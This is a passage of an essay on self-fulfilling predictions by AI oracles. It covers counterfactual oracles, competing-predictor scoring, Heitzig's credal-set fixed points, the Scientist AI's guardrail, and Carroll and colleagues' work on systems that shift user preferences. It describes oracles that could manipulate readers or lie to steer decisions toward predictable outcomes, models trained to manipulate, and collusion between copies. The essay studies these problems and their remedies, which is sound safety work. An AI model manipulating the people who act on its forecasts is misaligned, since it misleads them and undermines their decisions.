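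So an oracle that ignores its influence may accidentally settle on a forecast that brings about a bad outcome, while one that accounts for its influence may look for ways to exploit it. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that the incentive to exploit it can return unnoticed. If engineers try many training procedures and keep the one whose models score highest over time, they will favour procedures that produce influential forecasts, even if each procedure on its own treats outcomes as unaffected by the forecasts.

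### Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

Another approach is to ask a question whose correct answer the oracle can't affect. Oesterheld and colleagues note that most earlier work on oracles took this approach, including a 2017 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke. In a *counterfactual oracle*, a random device sometimes erases the oracle's answer before anyone sees it. The oracle is scored only when this happens, so it is rewarded for predicting what happens when nobody reads its answer.

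The oracle is scored only on occasions when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. The reaction map for those occasions is flat, which leaves the baseline as the only correct answer. In the simulation, the device erased one answer in ten and replaced it with 0. The oracle soon settled on 1, the average outcome after an announcement of 0. It did not settle on the trick answer at 2.5, because an erased answer has no effect on the outcome.

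The objection to predicting what happens when nobody uses a model applies here too, because anyone who reads the answer is no longer in the situation it describes. In the simulation, an answer of 1 leads to an average outcome of 2 when people read it. A reader who understands the question won't be misled, but still won't know what to expect after reading the answer.

The method is more useful when the answer, such as a proof, stays true after someone reads it. It also requires real erasures. A newspaper would have to withhold its forecast on randomly chosen occasions, and the oracle would learn only from those.

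### Making oracles compete

We could instead ask what would happen under each available response to the forecast, as van Amsterdam and colleagues recommended for hospitals. This works if the model simply learns from suitable data. But if the oracle is rewarded only for the accuracy of its forecast for the action people take, it can get more reward by steering them towards the more predictable action.

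*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) illustrates this with an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. A decision maker can take one of two actions. The first succeeds with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.25. If the oracle is honest, the decision maker chooses the first, and the oracle's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If it falsely claims that the first action succeeds with probability only 0.2, the decision maker chooses the second. The oracle's forecast for that action is correct, and its expected score is −0.56. No outcome will contradict the false claim, because nobody takes the first action.

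The decision maker's belief about the first action is then self-confirming, like the lender's belief about the applicants it turned away. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if there is one expert and the decision maker always takes the action that looks best.

Hudson avoids the impossibility by using at least two predictors and paying each one its own score minus the average score of the others. The decision maker considers only the most favourable prediction for each action, and then takes the action that looks best. Suppose predictor B is honest in the example above:

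| Predictor A's report | Action taken | A's expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| The truth about both actions | First | 0 |
| First action succeeds with probability 0.2 | First | −0.22 |
| Second action succeeds with probability 0.9 | Second | −1.19 |

Predictor A no longer benefits from making the outcome more predictable, because that would raise predictor B's score by the same amount. If both predictors understated the value of the first action, either could gain by reporting it accurately.

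Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew the true probabilities, and every predictor is honest about that action. He also proves that, among rules that treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve this. The main theorems assume that all predictors know the true probabilities. The theorems guarantee less about actions that nobody takes, since a moderate lie about those may not reduce a predictor's reward. The decision maker can extend the guarantee by sometimes choosing at random among the actions they would be willing to take.

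Because the rewards always add up to zero, the predictors can't all get more by colluding. But colluding doesn't reduce their total reward either, so the scheme gives little protection against copies of one model that share a goal other than reward.

Hudson's experiments used an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, in which a randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. The training deliberately accounted for how predictions affected the decision. Without competition, models became more accurate about the actions the decision maker took. Their accuracy across all actions improved early on but then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both kinds of accuracy and the decision maker's results kept rising.

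In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same model reduced this behaviour more than training that only removed the incentive. These results support the theory in a setting built to match it, and Hudson says tests in more complex environments, especially with real data, would be useful.

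A bank-run forecast doesn't fit the theorem directly, because it affects depositors without anyone choosing an action in between. Suppose two oracles each publish a forecast, depositors respond to the average, and each oracle gets its own quadratic score minus the other's. If one announces 0.1 and the other 0.9, the average is 0.5 and the true chance of a run is 0.476. The forecast of 0.1 is slightly closer to the true chance, so it has the higher expected score. An oracle can therefore gain by switching to 0.1 when both announce 0.9, but would lose by switching to 0.9 when both announce 0.1. Competition selects the lower forecast, which is better for depositors, but this depends on the average of 0.5 being below the unstable fixed point at 0.6. If that point were at 0.4, the same competition would select the higher forecast and make a run more likely.

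To apply the theorem, the newspaper could treat each possible announcement as an action and privately ask competing oracles how likely a run would be after each one. It would learn that the chance of a run is 8.1 per cent if it prints 0, 10 per cent if it prints 0.1, and 90 per cent if it prints 0.9. A newspaper that wanted only to prevent runs would therefore print 0, even though that forecast is false. One that insisted on a correct forecast could print 0.1, but it would be choosing that over 0.9 for the depositors' sake, since both would be correct.

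## An oracle that answers with a set

If an oracle writes the newspaper's bank-run forecast, it also chooses between 0.1 and 0.9 for the depositors. To remove that choice, Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a *credal set*, a set of probabilities instead of a single one, with a fixed rule determining which set. People would still react to the answer, so the oracle would still have influence, but it would have no discretion over how to use it.

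A counterfactual question also removes the discretion. Heitzig objects that its answer describes a situation the asker has never been in, because anyone who asks expects to hear the answer. He wants an answer that stays correct after people have heard it.

### Sets that contain their own result

In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle whether a startup will succeed. If the oracle announces a single probability p, the chance of success becomes g(p), which rises steadily from 0.05 at p = 0 to 0.95 at p = 1. g(p) equals p when p is 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, so the oracle would be correct if it announced any of them.

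An unbiased oracle might list all three. But the founder would then hear three numbers, and g describes only the reaction to one. The reaction map f now has to take a whole set C to the chance of success once the founder has heard C. In Heitzig's worked version, the founder reacts to the midpoint m of the set's range but finds a wide range unsettling:

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4

Here w is the width of the range, and 0.4 is the baseline, the chance of success if the oracle gives no answer. A single number has a width of 0, so f({p}) = g(p). The list {0.1, 0.8, 0.9} has a midpoint of 0.5 and a width of 0.8. If the oracle gives this list, the chance of success is 0.409, which isn't on the list.

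Suppose we ask instead for a set C that contains f(C). Adding 0.409 to the list works, because the range stays the same and so does the result. But {0.1} and {0.9} also work, and [0, 1] works however the founder reacts, since it contains every probability. Asking for the smallest such set doesn't help, because {0.1} and {0.9} have no member in common, so no set that satisfies the condition lies inside both.

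### Building up from no answer

Heitzig therefore uses a stricter condition:

C = {f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C}

The set C must contain the result of every subset of C that the oracle could give as an answer, and nothing else. Since C is a subset of itself, it still contains f(C), the result of the answer the oracle actually gives.

The empty set is also a subset of every set, and Heitzig lets f(∅) stand for the baseline, the result of giving no answer. Every solution must therefore contain the baseline, so no solution is empty. For the founder, {0.1} is no longer a solution because it leaves out 0.4.

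Let F(C) be the right-hand side of the condition. Adding members to C creates more subsets and removes none, so F(C) never loses members. F is therefore monotone under inclusion, and by the Knaster–Tarski theorem it has a least fixed point, which is contained in every other solution.

This ordering has an advantage over the ordinary ordering of numbers, in which the least and greatest forecasts swap if we ask about the bank's survival instead of a run. The least answer in this ordering is the smallest set, whatever values it contains. If the least answer about a run is [0.1, 0.3], the least answer about survival is [0.7, 0.9], which amounts to the same report, provided that people react to both wordings in the same way.

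Heitzig builds the least solution in stages, starting from the empty set. For the founder, the first stages are:

| Stage | Members |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.308 |
| 3 | 0.4, 0.308, 0.273, 0.227 |

Stage 3 comes from the four subsets of stage 2. Giving no answer leads to 0.4, announcing 0.4 leads to 0.308, announcing 0.308 leads to 0.227, and announcing both numbers leads to 0.273. The next stage uses all 16 subsets of these four numbers, and the stage after that may need up to 65,536. As in Kripke's construction, a number that enters the set never leaves it.

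If answers don't affect the outcome, every subset leads to the same probability. That single number is the only solution, so the oracle gives an ordinary forecast. The least solution is also a single number if the baseline is self-consistent. With a baseline of 0.1, the founder would hear 0.1. But a baseline of exactly 0.8 would produce the single answer 0.8, even though repeated updating moves away from 0.8 after the slightest disturbance.

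### Cautious depositors

For the bank-run map, let g(p) be the chance of a run after a single forecast p. Suppose depositors who hear a set C of probabilities react to the highest one, so the chance of a run is f(C) = g(max C).

With a baseline of 0.7, the stages add 0.718, 0.738, 0.759 and so on, approaching 0.9 but never reaching it. If the oracle reported all of these numbers, depositors would react to their upper limit of 0.9, and the chance of a run would be 0.9, which isn't in the set. So even after infinitely many stages, the construction doesn't reach a solution.

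Heitzig solves this by allowing only *closed* sets, which contain every number their members approach. The limit of the stages then includes 0.9. He proves that this limit is the least closed solution if f is continuous, meaning that a small change to the set changes the result only slightly. If f is not continuous, the construction may have to continue past the limit, as Kripke's does.

The result can still be awkward to report. With a baseline of 0.3, the least closed set is

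{0.3, 0.246, 0.195, 0.155, 0.127, …, 0.1}

The founder's answer is just as untidy. It contains every value from 0.10 to about 0.26 plus scattered points up to 0.4, and Heitzig finds more gaps when he repeats the calculation on a finer grid.

He therefore restricts answers to closed intervals. These also form a complete lattice, and F(C) becomes the smallest interval that contains the baseline and the results of all intervals inside C. His theorem has two main conditions. The first is that g is continuous and never falls as p rises. The second, which he calls no overshoot, is that announcing several values never leads to a result outside the range of results from announcing them one at a time. The least interval then runs from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated updating from the baseline would reach.

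Heitzig doesn't discuss the bank, but his theorem applies to the part of the map between 0.1 and 0.9. The following figures are calculations from that map, not results from his paper:

| Baseline | Reported interval | Chance of a run after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | [0.1, 0.3] | 0.246 |
| 0.59 | [0.1, 0.59] | 0.588 |
| 0.61 | [0.61, 0.9] | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | [0.7, 0.9] | 0.9 |

Each result lies inside the interval that produced it, so all four reports are correct. But the report raises the chance of a run to 0.9 when the baseline is 0.61, and slightly lowers it when the baseline is 0.59. The oracle didn't choose to cause a run in either case, yet depositors with a baseline of 0.61 would have been much safer without the report.

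Heitzig defends leaving out the more distant fixed points by arguing that someone who honestly starts from the baseline will not reach them. That is true of someone who revises a forecast repeatedly in small steps. The rule relies on this gradual revision, but nobody has to carry it out. Depositors hear one announcement, and a report of 0.9 would take them straight to 0.9 even from a baseline of 0.3.

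He also considers an interval from the baseline to the nearest stable fixed point, but rejects it because it may not be self-consistent. On the bank map, a baseline of 0.55 is closer to 0.9 than to 0.1, so the oracle would report [0.55, 0.9]. If depositors reacted to the lowest value instead of the highest, the chance of a run would be 0.538, which is outside the interval.

### Including every self-consistent answer

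The founder's least solution contains 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9, because the baseline of 0.4 is below the unstable fixed point at 0.8. Heitzig therefore offers an even-handed variant, the smallest solution that contains the baseline and every number that would be correct if announced alone.

For the founder, this gives the range [0.1, 0.9]. Hearing it leaves the chance of success at 0.409, almost the same as the baseline. The variant looks harmless here mainly because Heitzig assumed that the founder reacts to the midpoint of the range. Announcing 0.5 alone would lead to a chance of 0.417, and the founder's unease about the wide range lowers that only slightly.

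Cautious depositors would react very differently, because they respond to the highest value in the interval. The even-handed interval for the bank is also [0.1, 0.9] for any baseline in that range, so their reaction would make the chance of a run 0.9. If the baseline is 0.3, this interval triples the risk, even though it was designed to favour no outcome. The least interval, [0.1, 0.3], would have lowered the risk.

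On the bank map, the even-handed interval is also the greatest solution. The interval [0, 1] isn't a solution, because no report can bring the probability of a run below about 0.08 or above 0.946. Repeatedly applying F to [0, 1] shrinks it to [0.1, 0.9].

Work on other changing credal sets has a similar structure. In *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces*, Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that monotone, continuous updates between two nested credal sets have a least and a greatest fixed point. Iterating from the smaller set reaches the least fixed point, and iterating from the larger set reaches the greatest. For one class of processes whose updates shrink distances, they find a single invariant credal set that every starting set approaches. The bank's updates lack this property, so someone has to pick a solution.

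Heitzig calls the choice between the least and even-handed answers "a real modelling decision" and leaves open which is better. He argues that both are neutral because a rule fixes each of them in advance. This stops the oracle from steering the answer once it has the question, but the designer can still prefer a rule for the outcome it produces. On the bank map with a baseline of 0.3, one rule leads to a 25 per cent chance of a run and the other to a 90 per cent chance.

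### What counts as giving no answer

All these results depend on the baseline, but Heitzig takes it as given in his mathematics. He suggests that the empty answer could represent a refusal to answer, and notes that the proofs only require f(∅) to have some definite value. In an earlier version of the paper, he left open whether forcing this value into every solution was desirable or an artefact to remove.

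In practice, there may be no answer because nobody asked the question, the oracle refused to answer it, or a technical fault erased the reply. Depositors could react differently to each case. If a newspaper that prints a forecast every morning leaves it out one day, some readers will suspect that the paper is hiding bad news.

Suppose the chance of a run is 0.59 when nobody asks the oracle and 0.61 when it refuses to answer. The oracle reports [0.1, 0.59] if the first figure is the baseline and [0.61, 0.9] if the second is. With cautious depositors, the chance of a run is then 59 per cent in the first case and 90 per cent in the second. Both definitions of the baseline are reasonable, and the lattice gives no reason to prefer either.

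Measuring the baseline is also difficult. One method is to erase some answers at random and record what happens, as a counterfactual oracle does. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the model the oracle uses for planning. Readers would then always get an answer, but the baseline would be calculated rather than observed. Actual erasures would show how people behave when they know that answers sometimes go missing, which may differ from how they would behave if no oracle existed.

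### Acting on a set

Suppose a depositor would withdraw if the chance of a run were above 0.2. A report of [0.1, 0.3] doesn't tell her what to do. She could use the lowest value, the midpoint or the highest value, and the outcome depends on which of these most depositors use:

| Report | If depositors use the lowest value | The midpoint | The highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.1, 0.3] | 0.1 | 0.158 | 0.246 |
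| [0.61, 0.9] | 0.612 | 0.777 | 0.9 |
| [0.1, 0.9] | 0.1 | 0.476 | 0.9 |

All three habits satisfy the no-overshoot condition, so the oracle can calculate the same interval without knowing which habit depositors have. This is a strength of the interval version. But there is still a choice among outcomes, because after a report of [0.1, 0.9], how depositors read the set determines whether the bank will probably survive.

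The width of the interval is also easy to misread, because a credal set usually expresses uncertainty about which probability is right. Here, an oracle that knows f knows exactly what chance of a run its report will produce. If it tells cautious depositors [0.1, 0.3], the chance is 0.246. It can't report that number instead, because depositors would react to it and the chance would become 0.195.

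Some of the other values in the interval describe reactions to answers that the oracle didn't give. Others, such as 0.27, are included only because an interval can't have gaps, since no report within [0.1, 0.3] would lead cautious depositors to that probability. Heitzig's complaint about counterfactual questions therefore applies to most members of his own sets, although the set does contain the probability that results.

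He suggests a use for the width. An AI system's safety check might compare the estimated probability of harm with a limit before allowing an action. With a set of estimates, the check could allow the action if all of them were below the limit, block it if all were above, and otherwise refer the case to a person. This handles ambiguity sensibly when somebody is available to decide. A depositor has no third option, because leaving her money in the bank while she waits for more information is already a decision.

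### Learning how people would react to every answer

Finding the least solution requires information about how people would react to answers the oracle will never give. Rounding probabilities to two decimal places leaves 101 possible numbers, which form about 2.5 × 10³⁰ sets. Restricting answers to intervals reduces the number of possible answers to 5,151. Under the conditions of Heitzig's theorem, the oracle needs only the baseline and people's reactions to the single numbers reached by updating from it.

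More outcomes make the calculation harder. If the bank might survive, fail or be taken over, an answer is a region of a triangle instead of a stretch of a line. Heitzig's method rounds each region outwards to one of a finite family of polygons, so the stages must eventually end. For an error of at most 0.05, his bound allows up to about 3.3 billion stages. Most problems would presumably need far fewer, but each stage must also consider all the smaller answers inside the current one.

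Evidence about people's reactions is even harder to get than computing time. Only the report the oracle actually makes leads to an outcome, a problem Heitzig lists among his open questions. If the oracle always reports the set it calculated, it may never discover that it was wrong about how people would react to other reports.

Suppose the baseline is 0.59, and the oracle believes the unstable fixed point is 0.58 when it is actually 0.6. It expects updating to lead upwards and reports [0.59, 0.9]. Cautious depositors react to 0.9, and the chance of a run becomes 0.9, which is inside the interval, so the outcomes seem to support the report. If the oracle had used the right fixed point, it would have reported [0.1, 0.59], and the chance of a run would have been 0.588. Its wrong fixed point is a self-confirming estimate, and someone would have to try other announcements to expose the mistake.

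Training an oracle to report sets is also difficult. If it were rewarded whenever its set contained the true probability, [0, 1] would get the highest reward, so the designer has to penalise width, and the size of the penalty then affects which set the oracle reports. No one observes the true probability either, and a single run is compatible with every set except {0}.

Strictly proper scoring rules don't extend to sets either. If reporting the single number p always earns the most on average when the true probability is p, a set with two or more members is never the best report, so an oracle has no reason to give one. Heitzig cites work by Seidenfeld and two co-authors on the difficulty of eliciting such forecasts.

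He avoids it by separating the prediction from the report. A neural network estimates f(C) as a single number for each hypothetical report C, and ordinary scoring rewards accurate estimates. A separate search then uses these estimates to build the set, which earns no reward itself. This works only if no training signal passes back through the search. Otherwise the network could improve its score by making errors that lead the search to a report with a more predictable outcome, such as a nearly certain run.

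### The Scientist AI's answer to the same problem

Heitzig presents his proposal as an addition to the *Scientist AI*, a design from LawZero, the Montréal nonprofit where the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads research. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe agency as resting on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the means of acting on the world). They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. Self-fulfilling answers complicate this plan, because an oracle that can choose among them has a way of acting on the world. An earlier paper on the design, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), noted that even a purely predictive AI would in effect be free to choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to give.

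In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) respond by dividing the system in two. A *Predictor* learns to estimate probabilities from a fixed body of data, and its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. A *Scaffold*, made of separate, inspectable code, controls what the system releases.

The Predictor treats each possible announcement as an intervention and estimates the chance of a run after each one, much as the newspaper's competing oracles would. Each announcement has one corresponding estimate, so the Predictor doesn't have to choose among fixed points. That choice arises only when the Scaffold looks for a fixed point, a number q that the Predictor would still give as its estimate if q were announced. If several numbers qualify, the Scaffold chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, and may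 prefer a safer one.

If no number qualifies, the Scaffold can release one that comes as close as possible. In the earlier example of the road that every driver avoids once the forecast chance of a jam reaches 0.5, the closest forecast is 0.5, which is still wrong by 0.5 because there is then no jam. Heitzig's construction still has a solution in this case, since the Knaster–Tarski theorem doesn't need continuity. If drivers react to the midpoint of a set's range and the baseline is 0.3, the least set is {0, 0.3, 1}. But the least interval is [0, 1], which is correct but useless because it includes every possible probability.

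Heitzig suggests that the Scaffold could use his rule as its criterion, because the rule's only adjustable parameter is the kind of set allowed and it treats all probabilities alike. He acknowledges that the Scaffold releases a single output while his rule produces a set, so combining them would require further work.

They may also disagree. Bengio and colleagues add a *guardrail*, which blocks an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the predicted log-odds of a specified harm by a set amount α or more. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose the harm is a run, and its predicted chance is 0.3 if the system withholds its answer. Announcing 0.9 raises the log-odds from −0.85 to 2.20, an increase of 3.04, while announcing 0.1 lowers them. With α at 1, the guardrail would block 0.9 and allow 0.1.

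Cautious depositors react to the even-handed interval [0.1, 0.9] as they do to 0.9, so the guardrail would block it too. With a baseline of 0.7, the guardrail would also block the least interval, [0.7, 0.9], which raises the log-odds by 1.35. A Scaffold that chose the safer forecast would announce 0.1 in both cases, and that forecast would be correct. It would choose 0.1 because its designers had specified that a bank run is harmful, the kind of judgement that Heitzig's rule leaves out.

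The guardrail needs a baseline as well. Bengio and colleagues note that their measure assumes withholding an answer is the cautious option, and that cases where withholding is itself risky need separate analysis. If depositors panic when the usual forecast fails to appear, an announcement that still frightens them, but less than the missing forecast would, will pass the check.

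## Whether any selection rule avoids an arbitrary choice

The Scaffold relies on a judgement about what is harmful, and Heitzig's rule relies on a baseline. A rule free of arbitrary choices would presumably need neither. We might ask four things of it:

- It gives one answer.
- It ignores names, so the answer stays the same if we swap the labels of the outcomes or reverse the sign of the scale.
- It ignores the starting point, including the first forecast and the baseline.
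- It uses no outside values, meaning no preference about what happens.

According to van Damme's *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002), John Nash argued for his notion of equilibrium in 1950 partly on the principle that "a rational prediction should be unique". But many games have several Nash equilibria, so satisfying the principle requires a further rule that picks one of them.

The table compares the rules from the earlier sections, mostly as they apply to the bank-run map.

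| Rule | One answer | Ignores names | Ignores starting point | No outside values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | yes, except in ties | if the scoring rule does | yes | no, it favours predictable outcomes |
| Best outcome for the people affected | yes, except in ties | yes | yes | no |
| Dynamic stability or E-stability | no, it keeps 0.1 and 0.9 | yes | yes | yes |
| Least (or greatest) fixed point | yes, if f is monotone | no | yes | yes, once someone has chosen an end |
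| Updating from a baseline | yes, if it settles | yes | no | yes |
| Fewest variables | for the share, but not for the bank | yes | yes | yes |
| Competing oracles | yes, except in ties | yes | yes | yes, once someone has chosen how to average |
| Heitzig's least interval | one set | yes | no | yes |
| Heitzig's even-handed interval | one set | yes | mostly | yes |

Another fault of accuracy is that it selects a false forecast for the bank, namely 1. The table omits the reinforcement learner that starts from zero because the extra solutions to its equation are mistakes.

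Competition between oracles comes closest to meeting all four requirements. It fails when there is a tie, and a short argument shows that no rule of this kind can avoid ties.

### Swapping the names

Suppose that two companies sell phone chargers that work equally well, and buyers want whichever kind most other people will buy. A newspaper announces a probability p that charger A will become the standard, and the probability then becomes

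f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.5)(p − 0.9)

The self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The map is symmetric, with f(1 − p) = 1 − f(p), so the same formula would apply to a newspaper that forecast the success of charger B instead.

If a rule uses only f and returns a single number r, it returns r again when we swap the names of the chargers, because f stays the same. But r is now the probability that B wins, so the probability that A wins is 1 − r. A rule that ignores names must give A the same probability either way, so r = 1 − r, and r is 0.5.

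That forecast is self-consistent, but the slope of f there is 1.24, so repeated updating moves away from it. It is also the least accurate of the three, with an expected quadratic score of 0.5 against 0.82 for the others. So a rule that ignores names, uses only f, and returns one correct forecast can't always return a dynamically stable one.

The newspaper could report a set, such as the interval from 0.1 to 0.9, and let buyers decide how to use it. Or it could toss a coin to choose between announcing 0.1 and 0.9. Either announcement would be correct, and the procedure treats the two companies alike, but the result of the toss would largely determine which of them prospers.

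More information can also break the tie. If the probability that A wins is 0.52 when nobody publishes a forecast, updating from there leads to 0.9. If we swap the names, the starting probability is 0.48 and updating leads to 0.1, which is the same forecast about the same charger. This rule uses a fact that f doesn't contain, so the proof doesn't apply to it. But its result depends on the starting point, so it fails a different requirement.

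Real markets are rarely this symmetric, but near-symmetry causes almost as much trouble. Competing oracles would settle on 0.1 if the unstable fixed point were at 0.501, but on 0.9 if it were at 0.499. Nobody could estimate people's reactions that precisely, so an error in the third decimal place would determine the forecast.

Which oracle wins the competition also depends on how the newspaper combines their forecasts. Suppose the fixed points are 0.2, 0.58 and 0.9, with 0.58 unstable. The ordinary average of 0.2 and 0.9 is 0.55. This makes the true probability slightly below 0.55, so the oracle that announced 0.2 scores higher. But averaging the log-odds, another common method, gives 0.6. This makes the true probability higher than 0.6, so the oracle that announced 0.9 wins.

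### Which end means "no information"

Taking the least fixed point fails the demand about names even without symmetry, because it depends on whether we measure how good things are or how bad. Let U solve the Koopmans equation, and let V = −U measure disutility. Then

V(C) = −W(c1, −V(SC))

This is another monotone equation of the same form, and its solutions are those of the original with the sign reversed. Reversing the sign reverses the order, so the least V corresponds to the greatest U.

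For a life of zero consumption with the square-root aggregator, the possible utilities are 0 and 0.25, and the possible disutilities are 0 and −0.25. An economist who always takes the least solution assigns this life a utility of 0 when working with utilities, but assigns the same life a utility of 0.25 when working with disutilities. To defend the least solution, the economist must explain why low utility rather than low disutility represents the absence of information.

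Starting from zero avoids this problem because changing the sign leaves zero unchanged. But the result depends on where zero is on the utility scale, and a general aggregator, unlike a sum of rewards, has no natural zero. Suppose the economist subtracts 0.01 from every utility and adjusts the aggregator to match. Zero on the new scale is 0.01 on the old one, and repeated updating from there raises the estimate towards 0.25 on the old scale instead of leaving it at 0.

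Kripke didn't have this difficulty. His starting value, "undefined", comes below both "true" and "false", so swapping them leaves his order unchanged. Ordering sets by inclusion has the same advantage.

Ordering sets by inclusion still leaves a choice between starting from the smallest set and starting from the largest, and game theorists usually start from the largest. They begin with every action available to every player, delete any action that isn't a best response to some belief about what the others will do, and repeat with the actions that remain. They call the surviving actions *rationalizable*. As van Damme explains, the surviving set is the largest fixed point of a monotone map on sets, whereas Heitzig reports the smallest. Either start can be seen as a state of ignorance, since the smallest set has not yet admitted any value and the largest has not yet excluded any. On the bank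 map, the two starts can lead to different intervals.

Heitzig's rule also needs its baseline. If the condition covered only the non-empty subsets of an answer, the empty set would satisfy it. The smallest solution would then always be the empty set, so the oracle would never answer anything.

### Best by whose standard?

Choosing the best outcome avoids both the symmetry problem (except in ties) and the question of where to start, but someone has to say what counts as best. This is easy for the bank, because depositors would rather keep their savings. It is harder when we are selecting a standard of what is good. In the cake example, one utility ranks never eating first and another ranks it last, so we end up choosing whichever utility we used to judge the results.

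*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for AI systems that can change what their users want. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. Bob initially wants never to see them, even if he later comes to believe them. If he sees them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see them always, even if he would otherwise recover. No policy is best by both his initial preferences and the ones he has as a conspiracy theorist.

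Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for such a system. Another of their characters, Derek, wants most to be a poet but would hate being one.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | How it fares |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts Bob if the system plans more than two steps ahead |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts Bob even if it plans only one step |
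| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early wishes, and makes Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on improving that path, and can still push Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring the future | Can favour clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
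| Privileged reward | The standard that the designer considers correct | Requires a value judgement, and can still lead the person away from that standard |
| ParetoUD | Every standard the person could come to hold | Leaves Bob alone, but often permits only inaction |

Maximizing the real-time objective means converting Bob, because he rates the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100, so from the third exposure onwards the total gains exceed the initial loss. The final-reward objective does not count that loss. Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles the final-reward objective, because people judge the model's answers after reading them.

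A designer also can't choose between these objectives from the mathematics alone. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. For instance, Bob might be a child who hates piano lessons but would grow up to be glad he took them. Many people would then side with the later Bob. A designer who knew only the rewards and transitions couldn't tell which story applied.

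ParetoUD comes closest to avoiding the choice. A policy qualifies only if every standard the person could come to hold rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among the qualifying policies, the system must choose one for which any alternative that is better by one standard is worse by another. This guarantees that no version of the person would regret the system's existence, but when the standards disagree strongly, inaction may be the only policy that qualifies. The test also relies on inaction as another baseline, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge is hard to define in practice.

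Requiring agreement wouldn't determine which credit rating to choose either. Owners did better under the high rating and lenders under the low one, so one side would object to changing whichever accurate rating was in place.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive notion of optimality when preferences change. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other in acceptable ways without one.

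### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Game theorists have tried to select an equilibrium using only the players' payoffs. Suppose two people each hold half of a bank's deposits. Each can withdraw and get w for certain, or stay and get 1 if the other also stays and nothing otherwise. When w is between 0 and 1, both staying is an equilibrium, and so is both withdrawing. This game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

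Checking each depositor separately can't decide between the two outcomes. Van Damme reports a theorem by Bezalel Peleg and Stef Tijs that makes this precise. One of their conditions is that a person deciding alone takes a best action. Another is that an outcome is a solution of the whole game if it is a solution of every smaller game in which some players have already committed to their part of it. In the bank game, each smaller game has one depositor, who takes the other's action as fixed. In both outcomes, each depositor's action is a best response to the other's, so both outcomes must be solutions. Any rule that selects only one has to reject an outcome that neither depositor has a reason to leave.

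In a 1988 book, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two grounds for choosing between equilibria. An equilibrium is *payoff-dominant* if it is better for everyone than the alternative. Here that means both depositors stay, since 1 is more than w. In a game like this, an equilibrium is *risk-dominant* if the product of what each player would lose by deviating alone is larger than it is for the alternative. A depositor loses 1 − w by deviating from staying and w by deviating from withdrawing, so withdrawing is risk-dominant when w² is greater than (1 − w)², which means when w is above ½. A depositor who thought the other equally likely to stay or withdraw would also withdraw when w is above ½.

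If w is 0.6, payoff dominance and risk dominance disagree. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, although they knew that its justification was questionable (van Damme and Carlsson, *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, 1993). Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995 and made risk dominance the criterion.

The case for payoff dominance is that the depositors would agree to stay if they could talk, and both know this, so they don't need to talk. Van Damme and Carlsson reply with a bet. You win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet, but lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. It pays to accept only if you are more than 90 per cent sure that the stranger will. Van Damme and Carlsson suspect that many people would hesitate even after talking to the stranger. That seems right, and it suggests that a careful person should not always expect the more attractive equilibrium.

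### What slight uncertainty selects

A later argument derives risk dominance, rather than assuming it, from the players' uncertainty about payoffs. In a *global game*, each player sees the payoffs with a small error. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) proved that in games with two players and two actions, only the risk-dominant equilibrium remains as the error shrinks to zero.

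To see why, suppose each depositor gets a slightly inaccurate reading of w. If w is above 1, withdrawing is better whatever the other does, so anyone with a reading comfortably above 1 withdraws. A depositor who reads just under 1 thinks there is about an even chance that the other has a higher reading and will withdraw. Staying is then worth only about ½, so this depositor also withdraws. The same reasoning applies to slightly lower readings, and so on down to ½. A similar argument starts from readings below 0, where staying is always better, and works up to ½. Depositors therefore stay if they read less than ½ and withdraw if they read more.

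As we wanted, this rule gives one answer except at exactly ½, and it doesn't depend on names, history or anyone's view of which outcome is better. But van Damme and Carlsson show that the theories generally disagree when there are more than two players. Suppose staying pays 1 only if all the depositors stay. The table gives the highest w at which each method selects staying, calculated from the rules for this special case.

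| Depositors | Product of losses | Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance | Small errors in reading w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.1 |

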